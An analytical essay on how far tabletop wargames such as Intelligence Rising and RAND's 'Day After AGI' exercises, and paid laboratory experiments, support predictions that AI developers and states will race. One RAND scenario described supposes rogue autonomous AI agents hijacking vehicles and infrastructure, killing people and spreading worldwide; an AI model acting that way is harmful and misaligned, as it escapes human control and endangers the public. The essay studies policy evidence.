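# Wargames and laboratory experiments as evidence about AI races

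## The claim that AI developers will race, and the evidence used in place of history

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to reach more capable AI first, in which the competitors may do less safety work to move faster. Many people who write about AI policy predict that the leading developers and their governments will race, and that they will fail to keep agreements to slow down. They usually support this prediction with historical examples, such as the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the space race, or companies competing for the same patent.

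Not everyone accepts that support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and lists critics' reasons for rejecting the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. Private companies lead AI development, whereas states took charge of nuclear work early on. Software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima showed how dangerous the bomb was. Even for those who accept the comparison, it provides little data. Nuclear history happened only once, as several of the reviewed authors admit, so nobody can check what would have happened if Washington or Moscow had chosen differently.

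Hatz still defends the analogy, because much of its use does not depend on close similarity. It provides concepts such as deterrence and warnings about policies that will not work, and it makes bold proposals thinkable. Only the warnings are forecasts, though, and some of them do depend on similarity. One is that rivals will consider a plan unfair if it locks in one country's lead, as the Soviet Union did with the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy. This warning applies to AI only if today's rivals resemble those of the 1940s.

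If no historical precedent is close enough to show how AI developers and governments will behave, the evidence has to come from situations that researchers create. Most of this evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which people act out an invented AI race, and laboratory experiments, in which people compete for real money under simple rules.

### Four claims in one prediction

"AI developers will race" bundles together several claims:

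1. Rivals spend too much or move too fast.
2. They cut safety work when a rival does so, or when they fall behind.
3. Agreements to slow down fail, or someone breaks them.
4. The side that is behind attacks or sabotages the leader.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A company can spend heavily on chips and keep its safety testing intact. Two governments can cut corners without either considering sabotage.

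The first claim needs a benchmark, because a company's heavy spending is not obviously excessive if it wins more than it spent. Economists use the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a paid online experiment in which two participants play rival companies and choose Safe or Unsafe development in each round. Each earns 1 for the round if both choose Safe, and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. On these round payoffs alone, both playing Unsafe is a Nash equilibrium, because either company would drop from 2 to 0.6 by switching alone. Both playing Safe is not, because either could rise from 1 to 2.4. The full game adds a prize for the winner and a risk that unsafe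 play wipes out the winner's earnings, so the equilibrium of the whole race depends on the size of that risk.

By this measure, rivals can spend "too much" in two ways. They may all spend the equilibrium amount and still lose money they would have kept under a truce. Or they may spend more than the equilibrium amount, which experimenters call overbidding and which a pure interest in money cannot explain. The difference matters to anyone who wants to calm a race, because better incentives ought to help with the first problem, but people who already spend more than their incentives warrant may go on doing so.

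Fernández Domingos and Han summarise formal models that support the second claim. In these models, the advantage of being first makes unsafe development attractive to each competitor even though it raises the chance of harm. The claim names two triggers. A company that copies a rival's shortcut could stop when the rival stops, but a company that cuts corners because it is behind has a motive to continue as long as somebody is ahead. Hatz also reports a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investing in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

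Agreements can fail before anyone signs, as the Baruch Plan did, or afterwards, when a party cheats. Evidence of one kind of failure is poor evidence of the other, because failed bargaining suggests that one side found the deal unfair, while cheating suggests that the means of checking compliance were weak.

The fourth claim is hard to test by observing whether attacks happen. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers can each damage the other's AI infrastructure, and fear of such an attack keeps either from rushing to build superintelligence. If the threat works, few attacks happen. An absence of attacks could then mean either that the side behind never meant to attack or that the leader held back because the side behind would have attacked. This is one reason people turn to exercises, where an observer can at least ask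 the players what they were afraid of.

### Tabletop exercises and paid experiments

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions as rival actors in an invented situation and see the consequences. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes a nearly identical definition from US military doctrine. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) gives a tighter definition, which *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) discusses. It has four parts: human players, immersion in a scenario, rules, and outcomes that follow from what the players do. The scenario can be something other than a war, such as business competition or a natural disaster.

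A tabletop exercise is a short wargame, usually a few hours of discussion led by a facilitator. The longest wargames run for days and can take a year to plan. The best-documented tabletop exercise on AI is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the facilitators' perspective. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. In each turn they choose their moves, in secret if they like, and the facilitator then adjudicates, deciding the results by rules, dice or judgement. Players can try almost anything, including bribing a rival's engineers, nationalising a company or blockading Taiwan.

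That freedom makes the method attractive but also weakens it as evidence. Two sessions differ in their players, dice rolls and earlier turns, so nobody can say with confidence which difference produced the ending. Tecott adds that adjudicators work under time pressure and out of view, often have teaching goals of their own, and sometimes push a game where they want it to go.

Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023), in *Wargames as Data*, describe a "trilemma" for game designers. A game should resemble the real world, absorb its players and produce data that someone can analyse, but each aim interferes with the others. Detail makes a scenario believable but makes cause and effect harder to identify. Removing detail makes the data cleaner, until players stop caring and choose at random. Designers also can't remove every real-world association. In SIGNAL, a game about nuclear escalation that some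 of the same researchers built, players treated the large unlabelled country at the top of the map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe. Invented scenarios may therefore not stop players from drawing on real history.

In a laboratory experiment, the experimenter designs a small game, pays people according to how they do in it, and changes one feature at a time. Unlike a wargame, it has no facilitator whose judgement could influence the result. Fernández Domingos and Han recruited their players through Prolific, an online platform, and varied only the maximum risk of a setback from unsafe play, which they set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. The method also yields far more data. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, while Gruetzemacher and colleagues took almost four years to run 43 games. But a participant who clicks "Unsafe" has no engineers, regulator or board of directors,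 and cannot contact the rival to propose a truce.

Some designs fall between the two. Reddie and colleagues describe the International Crisis War Game, in which people with nuclear and cyber expertise spend three hours as members of a national security cabinet while the researchers vary parts of the scenario between groups. To keep groups comparable, the designers scripted the adversary in advance, so a team's first-round choices don't affect the second round. This removes the back-and-forth between rivals, yet all four race claims are about how one side responds to another.

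Researchers have also begun to use language models as players, since a model can play as many rounds as the budget allows. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) simulates a conflict in which language models make military decisions, including the choice of targets. Its designers aimed for realism partly because Emery (2021) hypothesized that highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames produce more escalation, including nuclear use, by hiding the human and ethical costs. If Emery is right, simple laboratory races could make people look more reckless than they would be in office. Under the four-part definition, an exercise without human players is not a wargame, and a further argument is needed to treat its results as evidence about people rather than only about the models.

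### Validity and preregistration

A study has internal validity to the extent that it correctly identifies the cause of what happened in it. If pairs who face a 90 percent risk of a setback play Safe more often than otherwise similar pairs who face a 10 percent risk, the experimenter can attribute the difference to the risk. External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people and settings outside the study. This result would have external validity if a greater risk of ruin also made a real AI company more careful.

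Experiments tend to do better on internal validity. Defenders of wargames emphasize their realism, but Tecott points out that realism is not the same as external validity. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that wargames come closer to real decisions than surveys do. Tecott grants that this may be true but still considers it a leap to conclude that players would behave like policymakers facing the deaths of millions.

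The strength of a result as evidence also depends on when the researchers decided what to look for. A preregistered result comes from a test that they fixed, usually in a public registry, before they knew the outcome. An exploratory result is a pattern that they noticed afterwards. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains why this difference matters. Scientists commonly treat a result as significant when chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. The risk of a false positive stays that low only if they run a single test. If they run twenty independent tests on pure noise, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data may be unable to tell how many tests they in effect ran.

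Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people play more safely, but their planned comparison showed no significant difference. They also found that people tend to play Unsafe after their opponent has done so, but this finding is exploratory. It may well be true, and it is the more interesting of the two results, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment that could disprove it. The recurring storylines that facilitators recall after a series of tabletop exercises are also exploratory.

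### Possibility, direction and probability

Conclusions about an AI race come in three strengths. A possibility claim is that something can happen, for example that a government can sign a treaty to slow AI development and then secretly break it. A direction claim is that one factor makes an outcome more likely, for example that a company becomes more inclined to skip safety tests when it sees a rival skip them. A probability claim gives a number for how likely an outcome is, such as a 70 percent chance that some leading developer will cut short its safety testing next year to release before a competitor.

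One session of a tabletop exercise can support the claim that an outcome is possible, if informed players reach it without being steered there and for reasons that a real government might share. The session is evidence only about the players' choices, because the results of those choices are decided by the facilitator or by dice. If the Chinese team attacks an American data centre and the attack succeeds, the team's decision to attack is evidence, but the attack's success is an assumption of the game.

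A claim about the direction of an effect requires a comparison with other things held equal and a reason to think the direction holds outside the study. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most laboratory work in economics aims only to establish direction, and that critics who object to the size of laboratory effects are disputing a claim that few experimenters made. They use borrowed notation to show that direction carries over under weaker conditions than size does. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a factor X₁ and on many other things. The size of X₁'s effect carries over from the laboratory only if the effect is the same whatever the other things are and is linear in X₁. The direction carries over as long as Y keeps moving the same way as X₁ rises and the other things do not reverse it.

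For an AI company, Y in the formula is how often the company skips safety work, and X₁ is how far it has fallen behind. The other factors include regulators, lawyers, reputation and employees who might resign. All of these will change the size of the effect, but only something that reverses the effect would count against a claim about its direction. For example, a company in third place might decide to win customers by being more careful than its rivals. A two-button game would not reveal this because it has no customers.

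Probability claims need the strongest evidence, and specialists disagree about whether wargames can support them at all. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming* takes the common view that wargames are not predictive. Tecott finds it odd to recommend wargames for discovering the causes of behaviour but deny that they help with prediction, and suggests that repeating a well-designed game many times should shift a researcher's estimate of what a given factor does. That is a fair point, but it supports a direction claim and does not justify inferring probabilities from how often each ending occurs. If four sessions in ten ended with an attack on the leader, the figure would reflect the rules, the opening scenario and the sort of people who volunteer to play, none of which were drawn at random from the situations that real companies and governments will face.

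## Intelligence Rising: how the exercise works and what 43 games showed

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as a role-play with no fixed rules. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried it out with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's page on the project, Avin's first session had three players and "did not end well".

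Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the exercise with groups of 3 to 70 people, who usually chose their own roles and could attempt whatever they liked. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 of these events and notes that patterns were hard to find because the sessions varied so much. In September 2019 the three researchers and several collaborators met in Oxford for five days and turned the role-play into a tabletop game with set teams, resources and technologies. A second workshop followed in February 2020. When the pandemic began, the designers moved the game online, simplified its technologies and added conditions for winning and losing. They then kept the core rules unchanged for several years. Since 2022 a British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has run the game.

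### How a turn works

Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet or Microsoft for the United States and Tencent or Baidu for China. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated slide deck for briefing players, describes four to six turns of about 30 minutes. Each turn represents two years.

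Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and a stock of "talent", which stands for researchers, data and computing power. In each turn the teams negotiate, then each decides on two open-ended policy actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its talent to research or products. The limit of two actions makes attention scarce, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for regulating AI. Teams commit to their moves without seeing the others'. The facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and reports the results of secret ones privately.

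Suppose the Microsoft team publicly signs a treaty against more advanced AI until the safety research is complete, but secretly assigns talent to the banned work. In the same turn, the Chinese government team secretly tries to hack Microsoft. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give both kinds of move as examples. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die succeeds a third of the time, and three dice produce at least one success about 70 percent of the time. If the hack works, the Chinese players enter the next round of negotiations knowing Microsoft has cheated, while the American government may still believe in the treaty.

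Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. The tree has four levels and two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the first level, a general language model gives its developer an extra unit of talent. It also lets the developer build a text-completion product, worth one point of budget, and automated propaganda, worth one point of soft power. Some applications have harmful side effects, called "concerns", which reduce a shared global stability score unless someone deals with them. The tree also includes safety technologies, so talent that a team assigns to safety can't help it reach the top sooner.

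The most advanced technology in the game is radically transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A team wins if it develops this safely, or if it keeps one of its scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if any team develops radically transformative AI without enough safety work. When a team deploys its system, a dice roll determines whether the system is safe. Games typically end with this roll even when all parties keep an agreement to go slowly.

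### The 43 games and their players

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. It leaves out games that used a "policy tree" of governance measures, which the designers introduced in 2023. Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated all 43 games, alone or together. All three had helped design the game, and they wrote the study with Alexander Saeri, who facilitated none of the games.

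Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, including seven university courses, seven think tanks or non-profits, six student groups, six training courses and four AI companies. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 more than half were training to do so. The authors think the players' expertise made the games more realistic.

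The players' expertise, however, was mostly in AI rather than in holding high office. The study's list of clients has no category for governments, although three games count as "other" and Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) names government AI policy teams among the charity's clients. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully remote. A few Europeans or Americans usually decided what "China" did in the game.

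After each game the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing what happened and ranking how far eleven themes had featured, such as espionage and agreements between states. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games, and each then listed what policymakers should know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three facilitators then met and used a shared online whiteboard to sort their answers into twelve groups of recurring behaviour.

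The findings therefore come largely from the memories of three people who had been comparing notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. The study also gives few counts, reporting instead that events happened in "most games", "quite a few games" or "a small number of games". The account could look much the same if the facilitators had simply remembered dramatic endings better than dull ones.

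### How the races went

When companies did their research in public, they almost always ended up racing each other. They poached each other's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. Governments usually joined in by funding companies, buying from them or forming partnerships with them, and in a large minority of games the states raced each other directly. Companies spent much time telling governments how important AI safety was, but those aiming for radically transformative AI put most of their talent into advancing up the technology tree and turned to safety shortly before they reached the top.

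Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly. More often the race ended in hurried negotiations that failed to satisfy both governments. Theft of AI secrets was one of the most common events, and it could let a trailing team catch the leader in the final turn. In quite a few games the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In around a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories, which slowed the Western companies but didn't stop them. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games.

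Once a team had radically transformative AI ready, the facilitator in almost every game explicitly offered it the chance to delay deployment because of safety concerns. No team delayed. Many players knew about the risks before they arrived, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their choice. If 40 independent teams had all refused to wait, we could be fairly confident that fewer than about 7 percent of similar teams would delay. But the study does not report how many teams faced the choice, and the estimate would apply only to people playing this game under these rules.

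The game also discourages waiting. Players know it will end after a few turns, so a team that waits in the last turn gives up its chance to win, and a rival may deploy anyway. A real company that waits six months can still release its system afterwards. A bad dice roll also does no real harm, and after four hours most players probably want to see the outcome.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that a decision to pause frequently led to better endings. These pauses came before any team had reached radically transformative AI, when teams could still use the remaining turns for safety research and were not yet close to a victory they would have to give up. The finding that nobody waited concerns teams that already had the system, often when rivals were about to finish theirs. If real developers behave at all similarly, a plan that depends on the leader stopping at the last moment is riskier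 than one that takes effect earlier.

The evidence that early pauses work is weaker than it looks. The paper calls such caution "perhaps less realistic", and the groups that paused may have been more cooperative in other ways. Their better endings also reflect the designers' assumptions, not only the players' decision to pause. Under the rules, everyone loses if safety work is insufficient, so a pause that leaves time for more of it ought to help.

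### Which findings come from the rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the recurring patterns in a table, with the relevant game rules beside most of them. They do not separate the effects of the rules from the players' choices, but a reader who knows the rules can make a reasonable attempt. The following table attempts this for the patterns that matter most to the prediction of a race.

| Pattern in the games | Relevant rule | Main source | Race claim it bears on |
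|---|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | New AI applications cause concerns unless governments act early | Written into the rules | Rivals move too fast |
| American elections disrupt policy | A dice roll every two turns can change the president | Written into the rules | Agreements fail |
| Teams accumulate talent and power | A three-point lead wins | Encouraged by the rules | Rivals spend too much |
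| Parties secretly break treaties | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it complies | Encouraged by the rules | Agreements fail |
| The side in second place attacks | Victory conditions, with scores for military and cyber power | Encouraged by the rules | The side behind attacks the leader |
| Companies leave safety research until late | Safety uses the same talent as progress, but unsafe AI makes everyone lose | Players' choice | Rivals cut safety work |
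| No team delays deployment | The facilitator offers the choice | Players' choice, under pressure from the final turn | Rivals cut safety work |
| Last-minute negotiations fail | No rule requires them to fail | Players' choice, under time pressure | Agreements fail |

The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments took the initiative. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. This drop cannot confirm that real regulators will be too slow, because the designers started from that assumption. The government players' failure to take the initiative is more informative. Some were still working on misinformation, data rules or autonomous weapons while companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. But they had two actions per turn and, in most cases, probably no experience of governing, so they may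 have run out of ideas.

Every two turns, a dice roll decides an American election, with adjustments for circumstances such as unemployment and foreign interference. The study reports that American elections unsettle agreements and that China is more predictable, but it mentions no equivalent dice roll for China. How much a new president disrupts also depends on how the players portray the change, and the facilitators found that even American players were bad at switching from a president of one party to a president of the other. Gruetzemacher nevertheless said in March 2025, in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that events were bearing this out. He may be right about the United States, but a game with scheduled election shocks adds little support to his claim.

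Facilitators' rulings can have the same effect as written rules. An American government that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra dice checks, which stand for opposition in Congress and challenges in court. The study's finding that nationalisation is easier in China is therefore unsurprising.

Having several teams finish together is dangerous partly because each team that deploys radically transformative AI makes its own safety roll. The players determine how many systems are deployed, but the designers decided that a single failure leads to a bad ending. If each system had an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all were safe would be 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three.

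The game's rules reward teams for accumulating power and talent, because a three-point lead wins and talent speeds up research. Accumulation is therefore good play, even though it may look like overspending by rivals. The study does not compare the teams' spending with a Nash equilibrium or any other benchmark.

The evidence on broken treaties is a little better. After the teams agree to a treaty, the facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and explain how easy cheating would be given the effort put into verification. Usually at least one party defects. The question may give players the idea, but they were not simply accepting whatever the facilitator suggested, since facilitators also mentioned the option of delaying deployment and no team took it.

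The finding that "at least one" party cheated may also be less bad than it sounds, because it is compatible with most parties keeping their word. If a treaty has four parties and each has a one-in-four chance of cheating, at least one will cheat in about two-thirds of games. But the cheat was usually a team with a large research programme, and one such team may be enough to wreck a treaty. Knowing whether strong verification reduced cheating would be more useful, but the study does not compare treaties with strong and weak verification.

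The frequency of attacks on the leader is also weak evidence about real states. Every team has military and cyber scores, and the Intelligence Rising slides list military action first among the things a player can do. A team in second place near the end of the game has little to lose by attacking, apart from the risk that global stability falls to zero.

The motives the facilitators describe are more informative. Players on the losing side feared that the leader's AI would permanently lock in its dominance and values, and they sometimes started a conflict even when the leader had done its safety work well. The facilitators came to believe that rivals often need an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy before anyone deploys. A real government could have the same fear without any scoring rule, so the games support the claim that a trailing state might attack for this reason. They also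 suggest that better safety work by the leader would not be enough to prevent such an attack.

**The players' own choices.** The late start on safety research is better evidence, because the rules give players reasons both to delay it and to do it. Safety work slows a team down, but an unsafe system makes everyone lose, so even a player who cared only about winning had a reason to do some. Companies still postponed it, and some tried to get governments to pay for it or to share the cost. This shows that informed people can neglect safety while they compete, even when they have been arguing for it. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the neglect, because the facilitators ran no games in which a company had no rival. The study also does not distinguish companies that copied a rival's shortcuts from those that took shortcuts because they were behind.

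The rules didn't require the last-minute negotiations to fail either. Their failure supports the claim that agreements are hard to reach, which is separate from the claim that they are hard to keep. But part of the time pressure was artificial, because the session was about to end.

Facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the two teams spent most turns planning together at the same table. The Chinese side also tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American government did. Both patterns are evidence about how Western players who follow AI imagine China. Getting evidence about China itself would require running the game with Chinese officials and executives.

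In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety. The authors suggest that this could reflect the player's personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power, and they add that having such an advocate did not guarantee a good ending.

### The authors' stated limits and their defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They write that the three facilitators may have pushed stories in particular directions and are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. Their players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and came mostly from Europe and North America. The researchers would like other teams to build their own AI exercises so that the results can be compared, and exercises such as those at the research organisation RAND make some comparison possible.

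The game also had no teams for start-ups, although by 2024 these were producing many of the most innovative AI products. The designers included Microsoft largely because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and assumed the partnership would last. Facilitators could introduce other start-ups as shocks, but nobody played them throughout a game. This omission affects the claims about races, because more independent developers would mean more parties to any agreement and more chances for one to refuse. By 2025, Axios was describing games with teams for companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek.

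The authors reply that a few companies and governments hold most of the power over AI. When they added other actors to the early free-form games, those actors had few options and rarely changed the outcome. This reply is partly circular, because the facilitators decided what those actors could achieve.

The designers' defence of the technology tree is more convincing. They deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality, because they wanted players to take rapid change seriously and because a short timeline kept the political setting familiar. Avin and colleagues described this speed as a bias in 2020 and explained it to players after every game. By 2024, real progress had been closer to the sped-up tree than to the designers' own expectations, and professional forecasters had underestimated progress too.

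That is a good answer to the objection that the scenario was too fast to be plausible. However, it is the designers' own assessment, and they published no score for the tree's accuracy. The tree also contains no predictions about treaties, safety budgets or attacks, so its success does not show that the players behaved as real executives and ministers would.

### Later games and the evaluation of players

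More senior people have since played a related game. Technology Strategy Roleplay reports helping to design and adjudicate "high-stakes" games for a documentary by the production company Nice Light. The British Council's listing for the finished 2026 film, *Intelligence Rising*, credits the wargame to Marc Warner, an AI company founder. SXSW London's programme lists a cast that includes the retired generals Stanley McChrystal and Patrick Sanders and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Such players know far more about high office than most of those in the 43 games. But the film-makers selected them and edited the footage for an audience, and a documentary cannot replace complete records of many sessions.

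The facilitators also believe that the game changes how players think about AI, and they have run surveys and interviews to test this. In February 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues said this research was still under way. According to Technology Strategy Roleplay, a paper in preparation examines the game's effect on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Such an evaluation can show whether the game is a good way to teach people about AI risk, but not whether its lessons are true, because players may find a storyline just as persuasive when it is a product of the game's rules.

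## Tabletop exercises with officials and AI forecasters

RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs exercises in which more of the players have held high office than in Intelligence Rising, and a few have held the post they play. According to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the initiative behind these exercises began in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Experts disagree about what AGI means. Some require an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human, while others emphasise how quickly it could become superhuman.

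### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

Tabletop exercises predate the study of AI races. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes "The Day After ...", an exercise run six times between January and June 1995 about an information-warfare crisis during a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND had previously used the method to study the spread of nuclear weapons.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the AGI version. For two hours, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. They question the expert, discuss options that their fictional staffs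 have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat these steps. Players represent the interests of their office but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

In RAND's exercise, no one plays China and there is no winner. The researchers script both turns in advance, as in the International Crisis War Game, so the exercise can show how Americans might react to a rival's move but not how the rival would react to theirs.

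Because players need no preparation, RAND can run the exercise often. In October 2025 Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. The runs totaled more than 1,400 player-hours, with 13 to 14 people per run. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

The share of officials varies a great deal. Smith and colleagues list 50 players across four runs of Robot Insurgency: seven current or former principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one was a current or former official, while all 11 players in the fourth run came from government. Smith and colleagues pool the four runs, so readers cannot tell whether the officials chose differently from the analysts.

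RAND first invited officials whose offices dealt with AI policy, then officials whose agencies AGI might affect, and then people who had shown an interest in AI or whom earlier invitees recommended. This is a sensible way to recruit informed players, but a real Principals Committee would probably include people who had never chosen to spend time thinking about AGI.

During each session, a notetaker records the judgments that players struggle with and the capabilities and plans they wish they had. RAND analysts then compare notes across runs, looking for the issues that decisions depended on. These notes are a better record than facilitators' memories of games played years earlier. But the method also influences the findings, because analysts who look for the judgments behind each decision will tend to report that decisions depended on judgments.

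### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to an AI race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises what happened. RAND gives several reports in the series the same title.

In the first turn, US intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. The players had to judge whether that timetable was believable. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some of the options they identified would have given AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

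In the second turn, a leading American AI company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked the government for direct support. The players had to assess a claim from their own side, made by a company that would benefit if they believed it. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage.

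The players' recommendations depended on their beliefs about the advantages and risks of AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety risks were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

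This helps predict what an official will recommend once we know what the official believes. To forecast a real committee's recommendation, we would also need to know how many members will hold each belief when the crisis comes. Suppose 80 percent of people who believe in a first-mover advantage would recommend the aggressive response, as would 20 percent of everyone else. If three-quarters of a committee hold the belief, we should expect about 65 percent of its members to recommend aggression. If only a quarter hold it, we should expect about 35 percent, which is no longer a majority.

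The six runs cannot provide the missing number because RAND chose the players. Even a good survey of today's officials might not help much, since an election or a frightening accident could change who holds office and what they believe. The committee also only advises the president, who can ignore it.

Another problem with treating the beliefs as causes is that the players brought them to the exercise. Someone who already favours confronting China may find the idea of a decisive first-mover advantage attractive for that reason. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that intelligence analysts expect a lasting advantage and the other half that analysts expect rivals to catch up within months. If the first half then recommended more aggressive measures, that would be much stronger evidence that the belief drives the choice.

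A person can hold both beliefs, thinking that AGI will give its first owner enormous power and that building it in a hurry could be catastrophic. Many people who work on AI risk do. They have strong reasons both to speed up and to seek a deal, so knowing their beliefs isn't enough to predict which they would recommend.

RAND has also published a mathematical model of the race to AGI in which each side weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. Players in Two Moonshots reasoned in a similar way, but the model doesn't confirm their reasoning because it assumes this trade-off.

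The result most relevant to the prediction that AI developers will race is that informed Americans disagreed about how to respond to a huge Chinese programme. Some wanted to accelerate, and others wanted an understanding with Beijing. This is evidence that such people would consider alternatives to a race, but not that a deal would succeed, since no Chinese player was there to reject the terms or cheat on them.

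### Cooperation and escalation in other scenarios

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker that takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. For the players, whether to confront China or work with it depended on who was responsible. They told the facilitator that a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They considered these responses incompatible, because a country can hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Fear of further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures.

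In the second turn, players receive confirmation that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. All four groups then said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and that a back channel to Beijing should exist before any such crisis.

This is somewhat better evidence about causes than Two Moonshots, because the same people received new information and we can see what they recommended afterwards. But the situation also became much worse between turns, so knowledge of the attacker's identity was not the only thing that changed. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could let players identify the attacker quickly. Comparing those runs with the earlier ones would help isolate the effect of attribution.

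Players remained interested in faster AI development even when they faced a common enemy. In every run, some argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted plans for developing these rapidly. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. A government could follow all of this advice by cooperating with China against one AI system while competing with it to build the next.

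*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger set of ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, a virus that AI helped create escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. That race is part of the script, so it is not a finding. The players disagreed about where the thresholds for escalation and deterrence should lie, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

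European officials have also played a version. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Restraining its developer would mean admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had promoted as a national champion.

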